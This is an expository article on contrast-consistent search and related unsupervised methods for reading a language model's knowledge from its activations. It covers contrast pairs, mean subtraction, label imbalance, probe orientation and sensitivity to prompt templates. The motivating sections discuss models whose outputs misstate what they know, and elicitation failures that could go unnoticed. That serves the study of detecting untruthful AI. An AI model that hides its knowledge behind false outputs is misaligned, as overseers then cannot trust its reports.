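# How unsupervised knowledge discovery depends on human-written questions and contrast pairs

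## How a model's knowledge is read without labels

Unsupervised knowledge discovery is the attempt to find out what a language model knows by examining the numbers inside it, without using labels, which record the correct answer to each example. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It learns a good deal about the world from this training, but its output is an unreliable guide to what it has learned. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known unsupervised method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

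### Why look past the output

Burns and colleagues first describe how training can make a model's output untruthful. A model that learns to imitate human writing will repeat common misconceptions. A chatbot rewarded for engagement may learn to produce compelling falsehoods. If people reward answers that look right, they will also reward errors they fail to spot. Because the problem comes from what training rewards, Burns and colleagues doubt that larger models alone will fix it. They propose looking for the answer in the model's internal workings instead of its output.

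The wider problem is called eliciting latent knowledge, after a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates the report's central contrast between a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. The two give the same answers when the judge can see everything that matters, so a test on such questions cannot distinguish them. Christiano and his co-authors posed this as a worst-case problem in theory, while Burns and colleagues try to make progress on it with existing models.

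Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a neural network's knowledge in a measurable way. For each question, they collect correct answers and plausible incorrect ones, and score each answer with a quantity computed from the model. The model's knowledge of the question, relative to that scoring method, is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or its internal computations, so the two can be compared fairly. Across three openly available models and about 1,700 factual questions, the internal score did better than every output-based score they tried, by a relative 40% on average (14% for Llama, 57% for Gemma). In 9% of the questions, the internal score ranked the right answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

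Models do seem to contain knowledge that can be found, but Gekhman and colleagues trained the classifier behind their internal score on labelled answers. Their work leaves open whether anyone can find the same knowledge without labels.

### Activations and probes

A model reads a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The activations contain the information that later layers use to predict what comes next, which can include the sentence's grammar, sentiment and subject, and perhaps whether it is true.

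A probe is a small classifier that estimates some property of a text from a model's activations, without changing the model. Most probes in this field are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the activation by a weight and add up the results. If each activation is pictured as a point in a high-dimensional space and the weights as a direction in that space, the sum measures how far along the direction the point lies. If true sentences lie towards one end and false ones towards the other, the probe can tell them apart.

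Researchers usually train a probe on labelled examples. Instead of labels, CCS uses the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, whatever the subject. According to Burns and colleagues, this requires a direction in the model that separates true inputs from false ones well enough for a probe trained with labels to find it. The model must therefore be able to evaluate whether an input is true, and must actually do so while reading it. Burns and colleagues add that nobody knows exactly when these two conditions hold.

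### The procedure on one question

The first step is to write a question out twice, once with each answer. For "Are cats mammals?", an example from Burns and colleagues, $x^+$ is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and $x^-$ is "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts form a contrast pair, and nobody marks which one is correct. A pair of plain statements also works. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) uses "Cats are mammals" as the affirmative half of one such pair.

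Next, the model reads both texts, and the researcher saves the activations at each text's last token, written $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$. The last token comes after the question and the proposed answer, so its activations can reflect both. Burns and colleagues used the final layer by default, though the middle layers gave better results for some models.

The two activations now differ for two reasons. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. Only the second difference is of interest, but the first is large and easy to find. To remove it, CCS computes the mean activation $\mu^+$ of all the "Yes" texts in the dataset and the mean $\mu^-$ of all the "No" texts, and subtracts from each activation the mean of its own group:

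$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-$$

After this the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts no longer form two separate clusters, and the hope is that most of what still distinguishes the members of a pair is truth. (Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, which matters less.)

If "Yes" were the right answer to every question in the set, every "Yes" text would be true, and subtracting the group mean should remove information about truth along with the word. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using proposed solutions to school mathematics problems. When all the training solutions were correct, CCS did much worse than on a balanced set, as they expected. When all the solutions were incorrect, it did about as well as on the balanced set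 or better, which surprised them.

The fourth step is the probe. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in $\tilde\phi(x)$, adds a constant $b$, and passes the result through the sigmoid function $\sigma$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b)$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of weights, and $p(x)$ stands for the probability that text $x$ is true. At the start the weights are random and the probabilities mean nothing. Training adjusts the weights so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the probe is from what one wants of it. For each pair the CCS loss has two parts:

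$$L_{\text{consistency}} = [p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(p(x^+), p(x^-))^2$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence loss is zero when the probe gives at least one of the two texts a probability of 0. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, averaged over all the pairs.

Suppose the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2. If "No" has probability 0.2, then "Yes" should have 0.8, so the probe is off by 0.1 and the consistency loss is 0.01. The smaller of the two probabilities is 0.2, which makes the confidence loss 0.04. The total is 0.05. Here is the same sum for some other outputs:

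| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The second row shows why the loss has two terms. A probe that gives every text a probability of 0.5 is perfectly consistent but has learned nothing, and the consistency loss alone would count it as a perfect solution. The confidence loss adds a penalty of 0.25 per pair. On its own, the confidence loss would accept a probe that gives every text a probability of 0, which the consistency loss rules out. Because the probe uses the same weights for every pair, it cannot choose probabilities separately for each question. It has to find a direction along which the members of most pairs lie on opposite sides.

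Burns and colleagues added the confidence loss to rule out the 0.5-and-0.5 solution, but it also seems to help the probe find truth. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested the two CCS losses separately on Llama-2-7b, using five datasets on which the full method reached 87% to 100% accuracy. Accuracy was 81% to 100% with the confidence loss alone, but only 60% to 70% with the consistency loss alone. The latter stayed low even after they changed the training to block the 0.5-and-0.5 solution by other means. Their explanation is that the confidence loss draws the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. Any two texts look consistent along a direction with little variation, so consistency there is uninformative. CCS is therefore partly a search for whatever is prominent in the activations, and it succeeds only if truth is prominent.

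To get the final answer, CCS averages $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. Both estimate the probability that the answer is "Yes", but they can differ because training only pushes them towards agreement. In the example, the average of 0.9 and 0.8 is 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the answer is "Yes".

The answer could also be "No". The last row of the table swaps the two probabilities, and the loss is exactly the same, because nothing in the loss distinguishes the side of the probe that means "true" from the side that means "false". Somebody has to decide which side is which, and this choice is called the probe's orientation. For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues tried both orientations on the test set and reported the better one. They also sketch a way to choose without labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides of the probe, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" makes a false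 statement, and the side it falls on is the "false" side. This works in principle, provided that the model can handle conjunctions.

### A simpler variant

Burns and colleagues also describe a method that uses neither of the two losses. It starts with the same contrast pairs and subtracts the means in the same way. It then takes the difference $\tilde\phi(x^+) - \tilde\phi(x^-)$ for each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, called the first principal component. Pairs on one side of zero along this direction get the answer "Yes" and the others "No", though which side means "Yes" must again be chosen. The method needs no random starting point or gradual training. The reasoning is that the two texts in a pair are nearly identical apart from the truth of the answer, so the largest variation among the differences should come from truth.

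On the 2022 tests this reached 70.1% accuracy on average, against 71.2% for CCS. The closeness is less of a coincidence than it may look. Write $A$ for the position of the "Yes" text along some direction and $B$ for that of the "No" text. Schouten and Bloem, who credit Nora Belrose and her colleagues with the observation, break the variance of the difference down as

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)$$

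The right-hand side is large when the positions spread widely and when $A$ tends to be high where $B$ is low. These conditions are similar to those favored by the confidence loss and the consistency loss, respectively. Both methods therefore optimize for roughly the same thing, and their results seem to depend mostly on the contrast pairs they share.

The shortcut is more fragile, though. When Schouten and Bloem took activations from the full stop after the answer instead of the answer itself, the first component's accuracy fell to between 51% and 56% on three datasets where CCS typically scored above 90%. The right direction was still present, but it was the second component on a dataset about the locations of cities, with 97% accuracy, and the fourth on one of numerical comparisons. Something other than truth varied more, so the first component captured that instead.

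### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which covered review sentiment, news topics, short-story endings and yes-or-no questions, among other things. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% of them and tested on the rest. They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model directly, without worked examples, and taking the answer with the highest probability. Models often give one answer a higher probability whatever the question, so Burns and colleagues calibrated this baseline by moving the threshold until half of the predictions fell on each side. They also compared CCS with a probe that had access to the labels, which serves as a ceiling.

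| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean of these five | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |
| T0 (not in the mean) | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

The averages exclude T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The four-point gain is real but varies by model. T5 alone accounts for more than half of it, and on RoBERTa, CCS did worse than asking the model directly. On average, CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the calibrated baseline and the probe trained with labels. In 2022, the size of the gain surprised people less than the fact that a method that used neither labels nor the model's output could compete at all.

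Beating the output's accuracy by a few points is also a weak test of the original aim, which was to recover what a model knows when its output is false. Burns and colleagues tried to induce false outputs by putting several absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. It looks as if the model still knew the answers when its output was wrong. However, Burns and colleagues found that a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have come only from the unusual format. They did not test a model that deceives on purpose because they knew of no suitable set-up.

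A second experiment is cleaner but narrow. It used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, and placed the proposed answer in the middle of the text so that the output at the last token was unlikely to be informative. On Amazon reviews, CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for a method that used that output.

Later methods have outperformed CCS. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares it with a newer technique that also uses no labels. The newer technique searches for a set of answers that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. It scored 77.0% on school mathematics problems, while CCS scored 67.0%. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it scored 90.9% and CCS scored 63.0%, even though CCS was scored using its best layer and its better orientation.

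### Why the absence of labels might matter

Burns's main reason for pursuing such methods is that future models may know more than people do. A method that learns from human judgements works as long as people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Beyond that point, labels are unavailable or contain errors that nobody notices, and good results on easy questions no longer guarantee much about hard ones. A method that uses no human labels can apply the same computation to easy questions and to questions no expert can answer, so success on the easy ones is at least some evidence about how it performs on the hard ones.

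Burns offers this argument as a reason for hope. A model trained on human writing may represent both what is true and what a person would call true, and both would satisfy the consistency condition. The 2022 experiments could not distinguish the two because people knew the answers to all the test questions. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a commentary on the paper, calls the direction promising but says readers "got a bit carried away" with the results.

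Canavan and colleagues tested CCS and a range of other techniques on data meant to resemble real use, where some other property stands out more than truth, where nearly all the examples have the same answer, or where some questions have no definite answer. None of the techniques was reliable under any of these conditions. These failures can be detected on a benchmark because it has labels. But CCS is attractive because it needs no labels, and so can be applied to questions that nobody can answer. A failure there would not show up, and Canavan and colleagues warn that it could go unnoticed until it did serious damage.

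The scaling argument also relies heavily on the phrase "no human labels". *Position* (2026) describes how human supervision enters unsupervised learning in vision models through the data and the learning objective, and CCS should likewise be examined for what people supply besides labels. No one labels the statement that cats are mammals as true, but someone chose to ask about cats, made "Yes" and "No" the two possible answers, and wrote the surrounding text. If the method depends mostly on the contrast pairs, it matters a great deal who makes them and how.

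## What people supply before any training begins

CCS learns from contrast pairs, and people decide what goes into them. They choose the questions, reduce each one to two mutually exclusive answers, pick the words for those answers and write the template, which is the fixed wording around each question and answer. They also control how often each answer is correct and, once training has found a direction, decide which end of it means "true". CCS trains its probe without labels, but the 2022 experiments used labels at several points before and after training, and some of these uses would be much harder to avoid than others.

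### A film review becomes a question

One of the ten datasets Burns and colleagues used consists of IMDb film reviews, each labeled negative or positive. A review, such as "I loved this movie" in their appendix, is neither true nor false, so somebody has to attach a question with a right answer to it before CCS can use it. Burns and colleagues asked about sentiment, which the labels record. The same reviews could support other questions, such as whether the film is a comedy, and these would produce different contrast pairs and possibly a different probe.

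The template comes next. Burns and colleagues used thirteen for IMDb, eleven of them from a public collection of prompts and two of their own. With one of their own, the review becomes this pair:

- $x^+$: Consider the following example: "I loved this movie." Between negative and positive, the sentiment of this example is negative
- $x^-$: Consider the following example: "I loved this movie." Between negative and positive, the sentiment of this example is positive

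The plus sign only marks the first answer on the list, so here $x^+$ is the false member of the pair.

The template specifies which property of the review is in question. Without it, a review followed by the word "negative" gives the model little to evaluate as true or false. The two texts are identical up to the answer words, so any difference between their activations comes from the model's response to those words in that context.

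A person can write this pair without knowing what the reviewer thought, because the same two answers can be offered for every review. A program can then fill in the template thousands of times.

### Fourteen topics become two

DBpedia-14 is a collection of short encyclopaedia texts, each belonging to one of fourteen topics, such as Animal or Plant. Suppose a text describes a species of oak. CCS needs two answers and there are fourteen, so Burns and colleagues kept the correct topic, drew a wrong one at random from the other thirteen, and put the two in random order. If the draw gives Animal and it lands in first place, the pair looks like this:

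- $x^+$: the text about the oak, then "Choice 1: Animal. Choice 2: Plant. Between choice 1 and choice 2, the topic of this example is choice 1"
- $x^-$: the same, ending in "choice 2"

A person or program must know the right topic to choose a wrong one. The label therefore affects the pair that the probe learns from, even though the probe never receives the label itself.

Using the label to build each pair guarantees that one answer is right and lets the right answer come first about half the time. If two of the fourteen topics were instead drawn at random, the correct one would be among them for only one text in seven. For the other six, both members of the pair would be false, violating the CCS premise that exactly one is true. A yes-or-no question about one random topic, such as whether the text is about an animal, would always give a valid pair. But the right answer would be "No" thirteen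 times out of fourteen, and such an unbalanced set of questions causes its own problems.

The news dataset, which has four topics, went through the same procedure. The makers of the short-story dataset had already supplied two endings for each story, one better and one worse.

The table lists the inputs and whether each drew on the correct answers.

| Input | What it does | Did it use correct answers? |
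|---|---|---|
| Questions | Fix which propositions the probe can judge | No, though all ten datasets came with labels |
| Two exclusive answers | Ensure that exactly one text in a pair is true | For the two topic datasets, yes |
| Answer words | Create the only difference within a pair | No |
| Template | Tells the model which property is at issue | No |
| Balance of answers | Keeps truth from disappearing with the mean | Yes |
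| Batch in one format | Supplies the means to subtract | No |
| Choice of layer | Fixes which activations the probe reads | Not by default in 2022 |
| Orientation | Says which side of the probe is "true" | Yes |

Later work has been less strict about the choice of layer. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS performed best on their unmodified mathematics dataset, and finding that layer requires knowing the answers.

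### One question is not enough

CCS subtracts the group means, so its answer to one question depends on the other questions in the set. Simple algebra gives the strength of this dependence.

The final score is the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. It exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p(x^+)$ is greater than $p(x^-)$. Since the sigmoid always rises and the constant $b$ is the same for both texts, the answer for question $i$ depends only on the sign of

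$$d_i = \theta^\top\big(\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)\big)$$

After the subtraction, the $x^+$ activations average to zero and so do the $x^-$ activations. The values of $d_i$ must therefore add up to zero across the batch:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i = 0$$

With a single question, $d_1$ is zero and the score is exactly 0.5, regardless of what the model has learned. With two questions, $d_1 = -d_2$, so the probe has to label one "Yes" and the other "No" (or leave both undecided), even if the correct answer to both is "Yes". A thousand questions constrain the probe less, but it still cannot label all of them "Yes".

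A user can avoid this problem by saving the means from the training set and applying them to a new question in the same format. That doesn't help with a new format, because a different template or kind of question shifts the activations. Burns and colleagues subtracted separate means for each template, and also for each dataset when they tested whether a probe trained on one dataset worked on another.

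These transfer tests are among the better evidence that CCS finds something general. A probe trained on Amazon reviews, where the answers are "negative" and "positive", averaged 71.8% across datasets with quite different tasks and answer words, slightly higher than the average for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. The direction is evidently not tied to one pair of answer words. But each test used a batch of new questions, already in a common format, to compute the means. Someone with one hard question would have to write a number of similar ones before using a probe trained elsewhere.

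The same caution applies to Burns and colleagues' report that CCS sometimes does well after training on only one contrast pair, although results varied a lot between datasets. The means subtracted from that pair must have come from a larger set, since subtracting the pair's own means would leave only zeros.

### What happens when most answers are the same

Every contrast pair contains one true text and one false one, so true and false texts always occur in equal numbers. But the correct answer can still come first more often than second, or the reverse. Burns and colleagues balanced its position in all their datasets. Angsten and Hays (2023) point out in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* that this balancing requires labels, and they explain why CCS needs it.

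In a simplified case, the model places every true text at 1 and every false text at −1 along the direction for truth, and "Yes" is the correct answer to a share $q$ of the questions. The mean of the "Yes" texts is then $2q - 1$, and the mean of the "No" texts is $1 - 2q$. After CCS subtracts each mean from its own texts, the gap between the "Yes" text and the "No" text is $4(1-q)$ where "Yes" is correct and $-4q$ where "No" is correct.

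| Share of questions whose answer is "Yes" | Gap where "Yes" is correct | Gap where "No" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | −2 |
| 80% | 0.8 | −3.2 |
| 90% | 0.4 | −3.6 |
| 100% | 0 | (no such questions) |

The signs are still right at 90%, but real activations scatter, and scatter that would be harmless with a gap of 2 can easily reverse a gap of 0.4. The errors would fall on the more common answer. At 100%, the gap disappears and only the scatter remains. Finding the right direction doesn't solve this problem. In a diagram by Angsten and Hays, where "Yes" is correct for a third of the questions, one pair flips and a perfectly aimed probe still scores only 66.7%.

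The effect of unbalanced answers was tested on some of the 2022 models and datasets by removing examples with one of the two answers. On IMDb, accuracy fell considerably once the split reached 80 to 20. On RTE, a dataset of questions about whether one passage implies another, it held up until about 90 to 10. CCS coped better than expected on some datasets, but many questions of practical interest are more lopsided than this. One example is a set of questions about whether each of a model's plans would be catastrophic for humanity, where one hopes that nearly all the answers are "No".

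Canavan and colleagues revisited the issue in 2026 using GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school mathematics problems. They kept the problems for which they had one correct and one incorrect solution, both written by a language model, and varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. Using Llama 3.1 8B, they tested how well each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. Both CCS and the principal-component shortcut did clearly worse when trained only on correct solutions but, oddly, not when trained only on incorrect ones.

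The arithmetic above can't explain this, because it treats the two extremes alike. A possible explanation, though only a guess, is that correct solutions resemble one another more than incorrect ones do. A wrong solution can contain a small slip or be nonsense from the first line, so a set of wrong solutions may still vary along the direction for truth after the mean is subtracted. Anyone using CCS without labels can't tell a harmless imbalance from a harmful one.

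Canavan and colleagues also tried a task closer to security work. Each example was a sequence of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware, and the training set was 50%, 99% or 100% safe. They scored each method by the probability that it ranked a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the training set was 99% or 100% safe, only one method scored above 0.75. This was a probe trained with labels on an easy, unrelated task, comparing the size of numbers, so the make-up of the security data could not affect it. It scored 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the smaller 8B model.

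One suggestion is to ask the model directly for rough labels and use them to draw a more balanced training set. This might work, but it would make Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) depend on the model's output, which the method was supposed to bypass.

### Choosing which side means "true"

Orientation is a much smaller input than balance because it is a single choice between two options for the whole probe. Canavan and colleagues, like Burns and colleagues before them, chose the option that performed better.

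Choosing the better-scoring side afterwards gives CCS a small advantage over methods that cannot do so. With this choice, a probe that guessed at random on 400 test questions, the usual number in the 2022 experiments, would score about 52% on average and never below 50%. A probe with random weights can score higher, since its answers usually have some correlation with truth and choosing the better side makes that correlation positive. A fair comparison therefore needs an untrained probe scored the same way, and Canavan and colleagues include one among their baselines.

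When a probe works well, it takes very little knowledge to choose which of its two outputs means "true". Suppose the probe separates true from false with 80% accuracy. If someone knows the answers to eleven of the questions and orients the probe by majority vote, they will choose correctly about 99% of the time, provided the errors are independent. The eleven questions can be easy, as long as the same direction also works for the hard ones. The choice is difficult only when the probe's accuracy is close to chance, and then its answers are of little use.

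The conjunction test that Burns and colleagues sketch would avoid even this. Example questions in their paper correspond to the statements "Cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237." If the probe puts these two statements on different sides, the side where it puts "Cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237" is the "false" side. Joining the statements with "or" gives a true sentence, which the probe should put on the other side.

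All the conjunctions built this way are false, so subtracting the mean of a batch of them would remove what the test is meant to detect. Adding the "or" sentences would balance the batch, but a probe could then separate the two groups by the words "and" and "or" alone. It might be safer to join statements at random, so that about a quarter of the conjunctions are true.

In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (2023), Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang applied conjunctive logic to CCS and described the result as "fully unsupervised". That description is fair for orientation, but too generous for the whole procedure if the training questions still come from a set that someone balanced using labels.

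### The pairs do most of the work

The name of contrast-consistent search refers to both its contrast pairs and its consistency condition, but the results suggest that the pairs account for most of the method's success. Early readers tended to credit the consistency condition, because the idea of writing down a logical property of truth and then searching for whatever satisfies it was new and attractive.

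The principal-component shortcut has no consistency loss, and it averaged 70.1% where CCS averaged 71.2%. Burns and colleagues tested a third method, bimodal salience search, which looks for a direction along which the differences between pairs form two clumps. If $c_i$ is the difference $\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$, the method minimises

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta^\top c_i \mid \theta^\top c_i < 0) + \mathrm{Var}(\theta^\top c_i \mid \theta^\top c_i \geq 0)}{\mathrm{Var}(\theta^\top c_i)}$$

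This ratio is small when each cluster is tight and the two clusters are far apart. The ratio does not involve probabilities or negation. It averaged 70.2%.

All three methods use the same pairs, subtract the same means and answer according to the sign of $\theta^\top c_i$. CCS has an extra constant $b$, but it cancels out of the final answer, as shown above. The methods differ only in how they choose $\theta$, and no choice is best on every model. The principal component beat CCS on RoBERTa (65.7% to 62.1%), but CCS did better on UnifiedQA (82.1% to 78.8%).

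The estimated contribution of the CCS loss depends on the baseline. Measured from 50%, the principal component achieves 20.1 points of CCS's 21.2-point gain, or about 95%. Measured from the 67.2% that the models reached with calibrated zero-shot prompting, it achieves 2.9 points of a 4.0-point gain. The loss may therefore account for just over a quarter of the gain over asking the model directly, a modest but not negligible share.

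Changing the loss in other ways has made little difference either. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, 2023) introduced a loss function that, at one setting, produces a probe with weights very similar to those of CCS. A better setting gave higher accuracy, though this result is tentative. Schouten and Bloem replaced gradual training with an eigenproblem, a standard calculation that finds the best directions exactly and in one step. Their method measures consistency relative to how much the activations vary, and it performed about as well as CCS across a range of datasets.

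The person who designs the contrast pairs excludes most of the wrong directions before any of the three methods starts its search. An activation for a film review contains information about the film, the review's length, the reviewer's style and much else. Across a thousand separate reviews, any of these could vary more than whether the final word is correct. These are the same within a pair, so taking the difference removes most of them. Subtracting the means removes the average effect of the answer word.

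The loss still matters. When Schouten and Bloem took activations from the full stop, CCS performed much better than the first principal component. But in the original setting, where the pairs isolate truth reasonably well, a very simple search is almost as good.

### Contrastive or unsupervised?

One reader suggested to Burns that "contrastive" would describe the method more precisely than "unsupervised". The reader argued that besides having a lot of data, someone must be able to find parts of it that contrast in the right way, which in general would be as hard as labelling. Yes-or-no questions are a convenient exception, because writing both answers is trivial. The reader doubted that a set of such questions could reliably lead to good answers to open-ended ones.

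Burns replied that he considers the method both contrastive and unsupervised. Researchers can use contrast pairs with or without labels, so the two words describe different things. He agreed that it was less clear how to handle open-ended questions but thought that true-or-false questions capture the main difficulty. For example, a model could write several answers to an open question, and developers could use a method like CCS to reject those it classifies as false. Or they could train a model to write answers that people find useful and that CCS also classifies as correct.

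Burns is right that a probe trained without labels is unsupervised in the usual sense. The reader's point about the work needed to make the pairs is harder to dismiss. The IMDb pairs can be made without knowing the answers, as Burns says, but making the DBpedia pairs required the correct topic of every text, which supports the reader's point. For open-ended questions, Burns proposes judging one proposed answer at a time, which would avoid this requirement because it always gives a valid yes-or-no pair. However, if most of the proposed answers are wrong, the set becomes unbalanced, and balancing it requires the kind of knowledge that the method was supposed to do without.

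### A method without paired activations

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) is the newer technique that outscored CCS on school mathematics and TruthfulQA. Burns is one of its authors. ICM doesn't use a probe, subtract means or compare the activations of two texts, so comparing it with CCS shows which human inputs are specific to CCS and which are harder to remove.

ICM starts with a set of claims and looks for the best way to label each of them true or false. As Canavan and colleagues describe it, a good set of labels is logically consistent and "mutually predictable" according to the model. The second condition means that if the model sees all the other claims with their labels, it should assign a high probability to the label of the remaining one. Write $x_i$ for a claim, $y_i$ for its label and $D_{-i}$ for all the other labelled claims. Mutual predictability is then high when this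 sum is high:

$$\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i})$$

Suppose the claims are simple sums. If the labels follow correct arithmetic, a model that can add can use that pattern to predict the label of the next sum, which it can't do if the labels are jumbled. But labels are also very easy to predict if every claim is labeled "True". Requiring logical consistency helps to rule this out, because "7 + 6 = 12" and "7 + 6 = 13" can't both be true. This requirement plays much the same role as the confidence loss in CCS.

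The algorithm has to search for good labels because even 100 claims can be labelled in more than $10^{30}$ ways. Developers can use the labels it finds to train the model further. Wen, Ankner and colleagues report in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that training on these labels is competitive with training on human labels for identifying common misconceptions, checking mathematical solutions and judging how helpful an answer is. They also used the algorithm to train a chat assistant from the base version of Claude Haiku 3.5, which had only learned to predict text. The assistant outperformed one trained similarly with human supervision.

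These results are much stronger than those of CCS, but ICM gets them by using the model's next-token probabilities, which CCS was designed to avoid relying on. Burns and colleagues argued in 2022 that methods of this kind have limited use for their purpose, because a model's outputs come from training it to imitate people. If all the labels reflected common beliefs, they could be consistent and easy to predict from one another even though some were false.

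ICM also avoids the arbitrary choice of orientation, at least partly. Its labels are words such as "True" and "False", which the model already associates with different kinds of claim, so swapping every label should make the labels harder to predict. But the choice then depends on how the model understands those words.

Canavan and colleagues reused mathematical solutions that Wen and colleagues had supplied. Language models wrote the solutions, but the problems came from an existing dataset, and the search can only label the claims in its set. Canavan and colleagues placed each solution after its problem under the heading "Claim" and ended the text with "I think this claim is" for the model to complete. Someone had to write that sentence and decide that the model should judge whether the solution was correct, rather than whether it was clear or original. Someone also has to specify which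 labels contradict each other, for instance that two solutions with different final answers can't both be correct.

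## How the wording of the template changes the result

Every template in the CCS experiments, including "I think this claim is", was one choice among many. A person can ask whether a film review is positive in dozens of ways that a reader would take to mean the same thing, and a method that recovers what a model knows should give nearly the same answers with all of them. In 2022 CCS came closer to this than direct questioning did, but the test was easier for CCS than it looks, and harder questions have since produced larger differences between templates.

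### Half the spread

Burns and colleagues used 8 to 13 templates for each dataset, nine on average. For each model and dataset, they measured accuracy with every template and calculated the standard deviation, which indicates how far the accuracies typically lie from their mean. They then averaged the standard deviations over the datasets.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Probe with labels |
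|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 6.2 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| DeBERTa | 6.0 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| GPT-J | 5.2 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| T5 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| UnifiedQA | 7.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Mean of these five | 6.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| T0 (not in the mean) | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The claim that CCS cuts prompt sensitivity in half is based on the drop in the mean from 6.1 to 3.2 points. T0 is an exception. Most of the templates came from the research project that produced T0, so its training data probably included many of them, and its results were already stable across templates when it was asked directly.

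These numbers don't show what happens when someone writes a new template, because the probe had trained on all of the templates for its dataset together. To see why this matters, write the activation of question $i$'s "Yes" text in template $v$ as

$$\phi(x_{i,v}^+) = \mu_v^+ + s_i + e_{i,v}$$

Here $\mu_v^+$ is the mean for that template, $s_i$ is what the question contributes in every template, and $e_{i,v}$ is the part specific to that question in that wording. CCS subtracts a separate mean for each template, which removes $\mu_v^+$. Training on all the templates then favours directions along which $e_{i,v}$ is small, since a direction that works in one wording and fails in another has a high average loss. The probe has therefore already adapted to the wordings before it is tested.

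Zero-shot prompting had less opportunity to adapt to the templates. Calibration corrects for a general lean towards one answer, much as subtracting the mean does, but it only reduced the spread from 6.9 points to 6.1. Pooling the templates probably explains a good part of the remaining difference. In the same setting, the spread was 4.1 points for the principal-component shortcut and 3.7 for bimodal salience search, so about two thirds of the improvement over calibrated prompting did not require the CCS loss.

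A small spread is also easy to achieve when accuracy is low. Answering each of 400 test questions by coin toss would give accuracies with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the same as for CCS on GPT-J, where its accuracy was 61.7%. The UnifiedQA result is more impressive because the spread is nearly as small and the accuracy is 82.1%.

The 2022 experiment with very few contrast pairs comes closer to testing new wordings, because Burns and colleagues trained the probe on a single template and tested it on all the templates for that dataset. However, for each model and dataset they trained on the template with the highest zero-shot accuracy, which can't be identified without labels. A user without labels would have to guess which template to use, and the experiment doesn't show how much worse the results would be after a bad guess.

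### A prefix of absurd answers

Burns and colleagues changed the template more drastically by putting absurd answers before each question. The effect on accuracy was uneven across models.

| Model | Zero-shot, no prefix | Zero-shot, prefix | CCS, no prefix | CCS, prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 65.6% | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 75.5% | 78.5% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 59.2% | 61.7% | 61.2% |
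| T5 | 58.8% | 56.0% | 71.5% | 73.2% |
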